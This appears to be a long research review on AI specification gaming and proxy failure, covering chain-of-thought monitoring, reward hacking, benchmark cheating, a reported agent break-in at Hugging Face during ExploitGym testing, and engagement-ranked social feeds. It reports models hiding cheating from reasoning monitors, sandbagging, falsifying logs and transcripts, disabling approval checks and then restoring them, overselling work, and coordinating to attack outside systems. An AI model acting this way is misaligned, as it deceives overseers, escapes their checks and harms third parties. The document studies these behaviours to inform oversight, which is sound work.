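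"Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation" describes an experiment that penalised a model whenever a monitor detected cheating in its reasoning. This worked at first, but with more training the model kept cheating and stopped revealing it in its reasoning, so the monitor no longer detected it. The paper advises developers not to put strong training pressure on the reasoning itself, even if the model performs less well as a result.

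Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports a similar effect from an analysis of an existing training run that had put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Over the run, the model used terms related to reward hacking 61 percent less often, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

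Of every 100 hacks at the start, 11 were silent. If the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, there would be 126 by the end, 46 of them silent. Silent hacks, which a reader of the reasoning would miss, would have roughly quadrupled, but someone who counted only mentions of cheating would have reported an improvement.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible during training, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the model's silence about hacks in the other run. However, the evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, and the features Google counted are only an indirect sign of hacking.

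The reasoning was a useful measure of honesty as long as training didn't depend on it. Once it became a target, the model could improve its score either by cheating less or by writing less about its cheating. Some kinds of training on written reasoning may be safer. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes a framework for determining when developers can optimise a model's reasoning without making it much harder to read. The researchers are also preparing for the possibility that monitoring the reasoning stops working.

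### What gaming teaches a model

Fixing a test doesn't undo what a model has already learned from exploiting it. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They took a model that had not yet had safety training and gave it documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training process that they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

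As expected, the model learned to cheat, but it also began to misbehave in ways that the tasks had never rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its answers included reasoning about how to appear well behaved while hiding other aims. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 percent of cases. The experiment is less natural than its title suggests, because the documents gave the model exploits that it would normally have to discover or remember from ordinary text. But the documents described only how to cheat on tests, so the spread to sabotage still needs explaining.

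The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training, which rewards good answers to chat-style questions. The model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A wider range of safety training helped more, and so did preventing the cheating.

Another remedy, called inoculation prompting, takes less work. Developers tell the model during training that gaming the tests is allowed, then remove this permission when they put the model to use. In the experiment, the model cheated on nearly all of the training tasks, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. The usual explanation is that a model learns to be the sort of system that breaks rules only when its cheating goes against its instructions.

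Inoculation can also largely limit gaming to when the inoculating instruction is present. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models solved arithmetic puzzles and could tamper with the test. They tampered almost every time during training with the instruction, but hardly ever once the researchers removed it.

This leaves the faulty measure as it was. The model still earns its rewards by cheating, and it gets less practice at the real task, which hurt Phi-4-mini's performance in Wu and Tang's experiment. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes labeling training examples according to how they will be evaluated, so that a model can keep learning from a weak measure. The hope is that the model will behave better under a label for stricter evaluation. So far the evidence for this method comes from two small proof-of-concept experiments.

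### Cues that bring the behaviour back

Safety training in Anthropic's experiment removed the misbehaviour from conversations but not from agentic work. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether other repairs have the same weakness. They fine-tuned models on bad behaviour, applied a repair, and asked them ordinary questions with and without cues that resembled the training data.

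The first repair was to dilute the bad examples with good ones. In one test, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The resulting version of GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to ordinary questions, including one from a user who was bored on a road trip. When the user was instead bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were harmful.

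In another test, the bad examples were programs with security flaws. Even when these made up 90 percent of the training data, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of ordinary questions. When the researchers asked it to format its answers like code, the figure was 25 percent.

Training on good examples afterwards worked better. After 10,000 examples of helpful and honest conversation, GPT-4o gave harmful answers 0.41 percent of the time even with the code format. That was about ten times the rate without the format, but still low enough that most developers would probably call the repair a success.

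To test inoculation, researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction explaining that this was its job. They then asked it unrelated questions under the same instruction. Its replies were misaligned 22 percent of the time when another model had written the false training answers, and 12 percent when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. An instruction to give *right* answers to trivia also triggered misbehaviour after training on the other model's answers, but not after training on GPT-4.1's own.

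Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own output, so the second case is closer to what Anthropic did. Including the model's reasoning in the training data also made the cues less effective. But training another model, Qwen3-32B, on its own output barely helped, and none of these experiments used reinforcement learning. The results are a reason to look for hidden triggers in commercial models, but they don't show how common such triggers are. Dubiński and colleagues still think all three repairs can be worthwhile, because the repairs often reduce misbehaviour even when a cue is present.

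*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) later found the same weakness in a version of inoculation that relies on an invented word. Every cue the researchers tried increased misbehaviour, and an instruction that negated the original one often did too. The model seems to have learned to respond more to the word than to the meaning of the sentence.

Developers may at least be able to predict which cues are dangerous. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the strongest triggers produce internal activity similar to that of the inoculating instruction. This similarity predicts a trigger's strength better than similarity in wording does. A developer could use it to search for triggers before releasing a model, but only if they know the inoculating instruction.

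Deleting the bad examples before training also often fails. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that had learned by imitating another model's answers and had picked up some odd traits, including a tendency to blackmail people in a highly contrived test. Removing some small groups of questions from the training data did not remove the trait, but having a different model answer those same questions did. They still don't know which features of the remaining data carry such traits.

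### From a training run to a society

The repairs that came closest to removing the gaming either measured something nearer to the intended goal, like the browser test, or kept changing as the model changed, like the Qwen Team's monitor. Blocking one route to the answer mostly moved the gaming to another. Penalizing written reasoning hid the gaming, and inoculation confined it to a particular setting whose boundaries nobody can yet map reliably. Developers seem to be making progress overall. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A falling rate of detected cheating is good news, but it could also mean that cheating has become harder to detect. Someone who read only the reasoning in the Google run would have seen the same decline.

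Claim 3 is about a whole society, where repairs are harder. The Qwen Team had a record of every command and could compare the model's methods with its results, whereas the police in Christiano's example control many of the records that would reveal their failures. Wu and Tang could also discard a bad run and start again from the same model, but nobody can return an institution to the state it was in before its staff learned to suppress complaints.

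The incentives to repair the measure also differ. The Qwen Team wanted a model that could really write software, so it had reason to accept a lower pass rate. A company whose customers choose by pass rate would lose business by making the same repair, unless its rivals made it too. In many of Christiano's cases, the people who would have to fix the measure look good because of it.

The most successful repair also depended on an AI reviewer, because people could not read every attempt. This resembles the later stage of correction in Christiano's story, when people can judge a repair only by its results. People can still check an AI's reviews of code against samples that an expert has read, but they may have nothing to check its review of a law against if the law's effects take twenty years to appear.

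In one respect, though, these experiments test a measure more harshly than ordinary life does. Wu and Tang's models made 256 attempts at each training step, or about 51,000 in a full run, and could learn something about the tests from each one. Staff in a hospital or a police station find new ways to meet a target much more slowly, which gives inspectors, journalists and rivals time to notice. They have less time as AI systems take over more of the work that the target measures.

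## AI agents observed in evaluations and in use

The experiments on training and repair mostly started with a measure researchers knew was faulty, but evaluators have also caught models gaming tests that were meant to be sound. In January 2025, METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, was testing how well models write software and do AI research. Some models changed the scoring code or obtained the answers it relied on. NIST, the US standards agency, described this and several similar cases later that year. In one, the evaluator Scale AI found models looking up test answers on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets. Their performance fell by about 15 percent when Scale AI blocked the site. According to BlueDot's *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward* (2026), METR later reported that o3 in particular often "solved" research tasks by exploiting details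 of the scoring.

NIST treats a solution as cheating whenever it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no stated rule. This definition makes sense for keeping tests valid, but it doesn't distinguish a model that misunderstood the task from one that understood it and pursued a high score anyway. The difference matters for Christiano's scenario because clearer instructions can correct a misunderstanding but help much less when a system has a good idea of what people want and aims at something else.

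### Copying the known fix

Cursor, the toolmaker whose report Rogero cites, also makes a coding model, Composer. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes Cursor's audit of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on SWE-bench Pro, another collection of repairs to real software. An AI auditor read each problem and the record of the attempt, without knowing whether the attempt had passed, and judged whether the model had worked out the repair or found the published one. In 63 percent of the successful attempts, the model had found the published repair, usually on the public web and sometimes in the project's own history.

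Cursor then removed the history and blocked nearly all internet access, and the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. That drop is smaller than one might expect from the audit, since copied repairs accounted for about 55 of the original 87 points. So the model could probably have solved about three quarters of the problems where it copied a repair without looking anything up.

The distortion is clearer when the scores are used to compare models. Cursor also ran a second benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, in both environments.

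| Model (effort setting) | Score with open access | Score in the sealed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (extra high) | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |

Opus 4.8 beats Opus 4.6 by about 15 points with open access and by about 6 in the sealed environment. The open scores therefore make the improvement look about two and a half times as large as it was.

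These figures come from a vendor, Cursor, which has a stake in them because it promotes its own private benchmark as an alternative. Still, its own model lost 20.7 points on SWE-bench Pro, more than any other model in the study, and Cursor had little commercial reason to publish that. Searches and downloads were fairly easy for the auditor to detect because they leave a record, but it could miss a repair that a model had memorized in training. The rates also depend on the instructions, since models tried to cheat more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

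Jain accepts that a programmer who finds an existing fix for a bug in ordinary work has helped the user. Looking up the fix is a fault here only because the benchmark is meant to measure whether the model can work it out.

A second audit, by the company Datacurve, found different results for the older models. According to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026), Datacurve found that copying from the project history accounted for about 25 percent of Opus 4.6's passes on SWE-bench Pro and 18 percent of Opus 4.7's. Cursor had measured a difference of less than one point for Opus 4.6. Both could be right, because Datacurve counted copied answers while Cursor measured how much the score fell when copying was blocked, and the model may have been able to solve many of the same problems without copying. But the audits disagree about whether the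 problem is worse in the newer model, so neither is good evidence of a trend by itself.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. If some of these can't be solved as written, copying the official fix may be the only way to pass them.

Developers sometimes catch this kind of gaming quickly. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin of Poolside describe how a model the company was training gained 20 percent on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend. Its score of about 64 percent would have topped the leaderboard, ahead of much bigger models. The team was suspicious because no other benchmark showed the jump, and soon found that the model could read the project history. They could compare the faulty measure with others, which the investors and legislators in Christiano's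 story cannot do.

### The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, gaming prevented METR from getting a usable estimate of the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of work for a skilled person, that it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The time-horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

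| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. To conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, it had to rely on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. This kind of failure is worrying for claim 3 because people use such measurements to decide how much caution a model needs.

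METR nevertheless found the result somewhat reassuring. The model cheated openly, and OpenAI had noticed and reported cheating and concealment in its own use of the model. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. It added that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* (2026) cites a finding that complicates this reassurance. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned far less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, that it was being tested. It may have been less aware of the tests, or it may have been aware and left this out of its written reasoning.

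OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review was for confidential information and didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. R&D World reports that OpenAI itself acknowledged cases of "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in the model's system card.

### Ordinary coding work

Agents may game benchmarks in ways that would be rare elsewhere, because benchmarks have an automatic grader and often a hidden answer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), by the research group Transluce, instead examines 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for real work. The sessions came from Transluce's staff and from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions by open-source developers.

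Transluce looked for two kinds of behaviour. An agent *oversells* when it leaves the user with a better impression of the work than the evidence supports. It *evades monitoring* when it weakens a check on its work without permission. A case is severe if it is flagrant or has serious consequences.

In one severe case, an agent was meant to interview the user about a software project and record the answers. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty replies. Each time, the agent invented a choice in its reasoning and attributed it to the user. It then wrote up these choices as decisions for other agents to follow. In another case, a project required a person to approve any change before it went into the main version of the software. The agent removed the requirement, put in its own change and then restored the requirement.

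About 1.9 percent of the *SWE-chat* sessions contained severe monitor evasion and 1.8 percent contained severe overselling, or roughly 90 sessions of each. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports rates of 0.0 and 0.1 percent in Transluce's own sessions. The two groups of users may differ in their projects, instructions and choice of models, so 2 percent is not a general rate for coding agents. Transluce also warns against comparing models, because each worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

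Claude Opus 5 classified the sessions using a long written rubric. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued against each classification of a session as severe and could overturn it. People checked samples and revised the rubric. This procedure should remove many false alarms, but it does less to find severe cases that Claude missed, so the count of severe cases is more likely to be too low than too high. However, the rubric counts disabling a check as evasion even if the agent told the user about it, which some developers would excuse.

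No grader scores these sessions. The closest proxy is the user's impression that the job is done, which an agent can improve without doing the job. But Transluce found that severe monitor evasion often looked more like impatience. In its reasoning, one agent noted that the user had explicitly asked for a certain procedure, then called the repair too small to need it and skipped it. Because the agent had noted the instruction, it had not misunderstood what the user wanted.

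### Reasoning about the grader

Some models also reason about how someone will score or check their work, even when the task doesn't mention scoring or checking. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) call this *metagaming*, after players who use knowledge from outside a game to choose a move inside it. The reasoning can be wrong. A model can mistakenly believe that a monitor is watching, or correctly recognize a test but misjudge which answer it rewards.

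Like Højmark and colleagues, they studied o3 before its safety training. During reinforcement learning on capabilities, the share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although the training contained no such tests. Metagaming in the broader sense also rose on ordinary engineering tasks. The model searched its environment for a presumed grader and wrote more and more about "watchers" and a "scoreboard." Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, which also occurred in a test where reasoning length stayed about the same.

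Metagaming can increase without more misbehaviour. In one test, the model could give a safety board a falsified copy of its earlier answers. It reasoned more about oversight as training went on, but misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. OpenAI also found very little successful reward hacking during this part of training, so a model can develop the habit of thinking about the grader without a long record of successful cheating.

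Safety training had mixed effects. In a test that tempted the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent and misbehaviour from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent. In a third test, where a high score would stop the model from being deployed, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent, and the model deliberately did badly more often. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the improvement in the first test came from the model learning to behave well for good reasons or learning to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader.

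In ordinary use, metagaming seems rare. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of a sample of internal coding conversations and about 0.03 percent of ChatGPT's turns in another sample. These figures include only cases that a monitor flagged and a person confirmed, so they exclude any reasoning that the model didn't write down.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known case of specification gaming by AI agents occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and intended each to work alone, without internet access. It had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the most the models could do. About 95 percent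 of the agents involved in this case ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the tasks could not be solved honestly. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent cannot be solved by exploiting the specified flaw, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) found that 198 tasks had never been solved by any model. These 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

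*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs how AI agents began leaving messages for one another in a shared software store. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a way to do this. Others soon joined in, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

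Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task, and submitting it would have earned them a perfect score. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and believed that a second AI system would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI was not using any such check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past it. They tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, developed ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and looked for information about how the scoring worked.

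That search led them to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs. About 700 agents joined the attack, most of them on 11 July. They broke into parts of the company's production systems and downloaded four private collections of code. Early the next day a large share of the agents stopped running simultaneously, probably because an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

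Wijk and colleagues had an AI system read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list every motive it found.

| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
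| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was to understand the scorer in about 60 of the 100 cases, and to find solutions or records in about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely.

The agents' instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw, and in the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues examined, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds. One agent wrote that breaking into outside systems went beyond the intended scope, but carried on because "task impossible, peers doing it." A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it would be social engineering. Between three and six agents considered reporting the attack to a human, but none did.

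An explicit rule failed here, although a strict instruction had almost ended GPT-5's cheating on ImpossibleBench's puzzles. One difference is that the ImpossibleBench instruction gave the model an acceptable alternative, which was to report the faulty test. OpenAI's later experiments also suggest that instructions matter. Agents attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym less than a hundredth as often when they ran with the system prompt and surrounding software that OpenAI's customers use. That result is preliminary, and OpenAI obtained it after it knew what to look for.

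OpenAI reviewed past training runs and found that the habits behind the attack had grown during training. Cheating had increased over the runs that contributed to the incident, and in one of them agents had increasingly probed systems outside their task. For example, one agent that had to recreate a hidden program from its outputs found a way to reach the program itself, copied it, and earned a reward. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to use the message board. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but the remaining ones were enough for these habits to develop.

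### Two months of missed signals

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. Agents first left each other messages in the software store in May, during training, and an internal team noticed around the end of that month. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board, and the on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop it. The agents' activity crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, set up a fresh copy without the old messages, closed the known routes and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had built a new message board using a different method.

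Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face a day later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists as one of the main takeaways that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

This is better evidence for claim 3 than most laboratory experiments, since it includes a repair that failed within about a day of fresh pressure. OpenAI had records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and its staff saw parts of the problem several times without recognising it. But the failure was partly due to inattention. OpenAI had an automatic reviewer for customers' coding agents, which checks risky actions before they run, but had not used it in these tests. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each attempt that OpenAI tested afterwards.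 Failing to use an available repair is a different problem from being unable to find one, though either could harm a society.

The outside account of the incident also has limits. Wijk and colleagues agreed on their questions with OpenAI and spent six days there. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, supplied the records and could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. Their review concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the account of that part comes from OpenAI alone.

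The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read them. It made errors that they took some time to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They found no case where it lied, but weren't confident that they would have caught one. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts while testing their methods. These problems cast little doubt on the main events, which left traces in several places, but the figures for motives are less certain.

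The incident also doesn't show how common such behaviour is. It became public because it harmed another company, which had already announced the break-in. Developers don't have to report gaming that stays inside their own systems, and a developer that looks harder for gaming and publishes more of what it finds will seem to have worse models.

### After a score or after power

The agents stole credentials, took control of machines and organised themselves to get more access. Most of the evidence suggests that they wanted power for the sake of a score, although their behaviour looks like the influence-seeking in the second half of Christiano's scenario. *Are we existentially threatened by the type of AI* (2026) argues that the incident fits "score-seeking" rather than scheming, where a model hides its aims throughout development for some long-term purpose. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking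 AIs* (2026) uses the term *fitness-seeking* for a wider family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluations, and treats them as dangerous enough to need their own countermeasures.

Several details support this reading. Almost all of the agents' attempts at deception targeted the automatic scorer, and the investigators found only rare, weak signs that the agents wanted to deceive people. One agent that coordinated hundreds of others hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to its test. It seemed to lose interest in the attack after the agents it sent to look found no connection.

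However, some agents gave up their own chance of a good score by letting their target programs crash or ending their runs early so that others could learn what the scorer did. A system that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do this. Many of these agents believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag too soon, so they may have given up little. OpenAI had also trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and thinks the habit carried over. Even so, in 66 of the 100 transcripts the agent had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and some agents' reasoning mentioned building up general capabilities for the group. By 13 July the agents had obtained administrator access to the software store, and Wijk and colleagues don't know what, if anything, they did with it.

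The agents' behavior is probably best described as pursuit of a proxy that led to power-seeking as a means. Christiano expected influence-seeking systems to cause abrupt failures and systems that pursue a measure to cause mostly slow ones. This case makes that distinction less useful as a guide to danger, because agents that were mainly pursuing a score broke into another company within a few days, when access to its systems looked useful for getting one. The motive still affects what would stop them. A score-seeking agent has no reason to keep its access once the score is settled, and removing the impossible tasks would have removed much of the incentive to break in. Neither would be true of an agent that sought power for its own sake.

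Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave her personal view on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, calling the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one. The agents had written out their plans plainly and made little effort to hide them from people. METR had warned in June that later models might be harder to read.

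## Platforms and institutions run by a measure

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were pursuing a score that mattered to nobody outside the test, whereas Christiano's scenario is about measures used to steer companies, police forces and legislatures. The evidence closest to that scenario comes from AI products that serve very large numbers of people and from public services that managers have run by numerical measures for decades.

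### Feeds ranked by engagement

When someone opens the For You page on X, formerly Twitter, the system gathers about 1,700 posts, predicts how likely that person is to like each one, reply to it or react in some other way, and ranks the posts by those predictions. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) cites weights from the company's 2023 code release, under which a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. Engagement is a proxy for what readers value, but people reply to posts that infuriate them as well as posts that interest them, and a predicted reply raises a post's rank in either case.

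*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2023 study of how far the proxy had drifted. For each of 806 American users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked the user about each tweet.

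| What users reported | Effect of engagement ranking, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the opposing side afterwards | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see tweets like these, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like these, political topics | −0.18 |

Overall, engagement was a slightly useful guide to what people wanted, but for political tweets, ranking by engagement was worse than showing the newest first. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so a manager who watched only time spent would have seen an improvement.

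Platforms could instead rank by what people say they want, but a stated preference is also a proxy. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's tweets this way, the feed became less angry and less partisan. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. A variant that broke ties against hostile tweets largely avoided this. The test had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a real platform might do better.

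*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation for the drift. The study, conducted in autumn 2024, compared the values that 715 users said they held with the values expressed in their feeds. The accounts users followed matched their values moderately well (average correlation 0.30), but the posts the algorithm promoted from those accounts tended to go against the user's values (correlation −0.15). Users' likes and reposts matched their values, while their replies matched much less well and, among Democrats, went slightly against them. A ranking that weights replies heavily could therefore keep showing people posts they argue with.

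Nobody has tested that explanation causally, and the data on personal engagement come from only 149 people. In a replication, the promoted posts aligned slightly with Republicans' values but still went against Democrats'. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) makes the bolder claim that the feed drifts further from what people care about as the algorithm gets better at reading them. That would directly support claim 2, but the study compared users and posts, not algorithms of differing quality.

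Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016. Seven years later, Milli and colleagues audited it from outside the company, using a browser extension. Platforms have made partial repairs since. At a workshop that Milli and colleagues describe, 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that adding survey answers to the ranking can improve user retention, so a company can make this repair without losing users. Engagement is still the main target, partly because survey answers are much scarcer than clicks.

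### Whether feeds change their users

A feed full of angry tweets could be unpleasant to read without having a lasting effect on its readers. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a newest-first feed. Those users spent much less time on the platforms but reported no significant change in polarization (Princeton SPIA, 2023). The change also exposed them to more political and untrustworthy content. Other Meta experiments, which limited reshared posts or showed people less from like-minded sources, also found no effect on political attitudes. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for YouTube.

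Switching off a ranked feed may not reveal its effects if they persist afterwards. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid nearly 5,000 American users to spend about seven weeks in 2023 on either the ranked feed or the chronological one. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved users' views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed party loyalty or hostility between the parties.

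The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking was gone. As in the training experiments, removing the faulty measure didn't undo its effects. The comparison is imperfect because only about a quarter of people had chosen the chronological feed, and they may differ from the rest in how easily a feed can influence them.

The largest test of alternatives so far ran for six months around the 2024 US election. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five rankings designed to inform users or help them get along. One ranking moved constructive comments up, and another added news from reliable sources. On average, the new rankings reduced hostility between the parties by 0.03 standard deviations. This effect is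 tiny, but the matching change of 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree warmth scale equals about two and a half years of the long-run rise in hostility in the United States. Well-being and knowledge of the news didn't change, and users reported slightly worse experiences. Active time fell on Facebook and Reddit but rose on X.

All these experiments change what a few thousand people see while everyone else's feed stays the same. If writers have learned to be angry because anger gets replies, a participant whose feed favors calmer posts is still choosing from a supply of angry ones. An experiment on individuals can't detect this effect, so the small results limit only how much a feed could affect one reader in a few months, not how much it could affect a society.

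Stuart Russell made a much stronger claim in *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that a system built to maximise clicks will learn to make people more predictable by changing their preferences, and that people with extreme political views are easier to predict. He listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

A system can do this by design only if it is rewarded for later clicks. A ranker that only predicts the reaction to the next post isn't rewarded for changing the reader, though it may do so by accident, while one that learns from weeks of engagement could be. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-wrote, demonstrated the difference with simulated users. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning on long-run engagement drove the users' preferences to a single point, and a short-sighted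 recommender did the same to a lesser degree. With random recommendations, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted the opposite way. The simulation shows that Russell's mechanism is coherent, but it assumes a particular model of how people's tastes change, and according to the paper, nobody had measured how much of this occurs in practice.

Evidence about real users is limited and mixed. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one study in which people who followed recommendations clicked in increasingly similar ways, as Russell would expect. But the system was also offering them a narrower selection, which makes people look more predictable even if their tastes haven't changed. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) notes that some earlier audits found that feeds push people further in the direction they already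 lean, while others found a quick drift towards popular and harmless content.

None of the experiments on attitudes measured predictability. A proper test would randomly assign people to recommenders with long or short planning horizons, then check whether the choices of people in the long-horizon group became easier to predict *outside* the feed. Until someone runs that test, it is reasonable to think that feeds can shift what some people follow and believe, but that Russell's explanation of why is unproven. It is also simpler for a system to give people what they already react to than to change them, and that is enough to explain the results of the Twitter and X audits.

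### A cost, a thumbs-up and a goblin

A proxy can fail even when no one exploits it. Many American health systems use software to pick out patients who need extra care, such as more appointments and a dedicated nurse. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

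The score predicted cost well, and cost does rise with illness. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. At the score that automatically qualified people for the programme, Black patients had about 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. If the programme had treated equally sick people equally, the Black share of those who qualified would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

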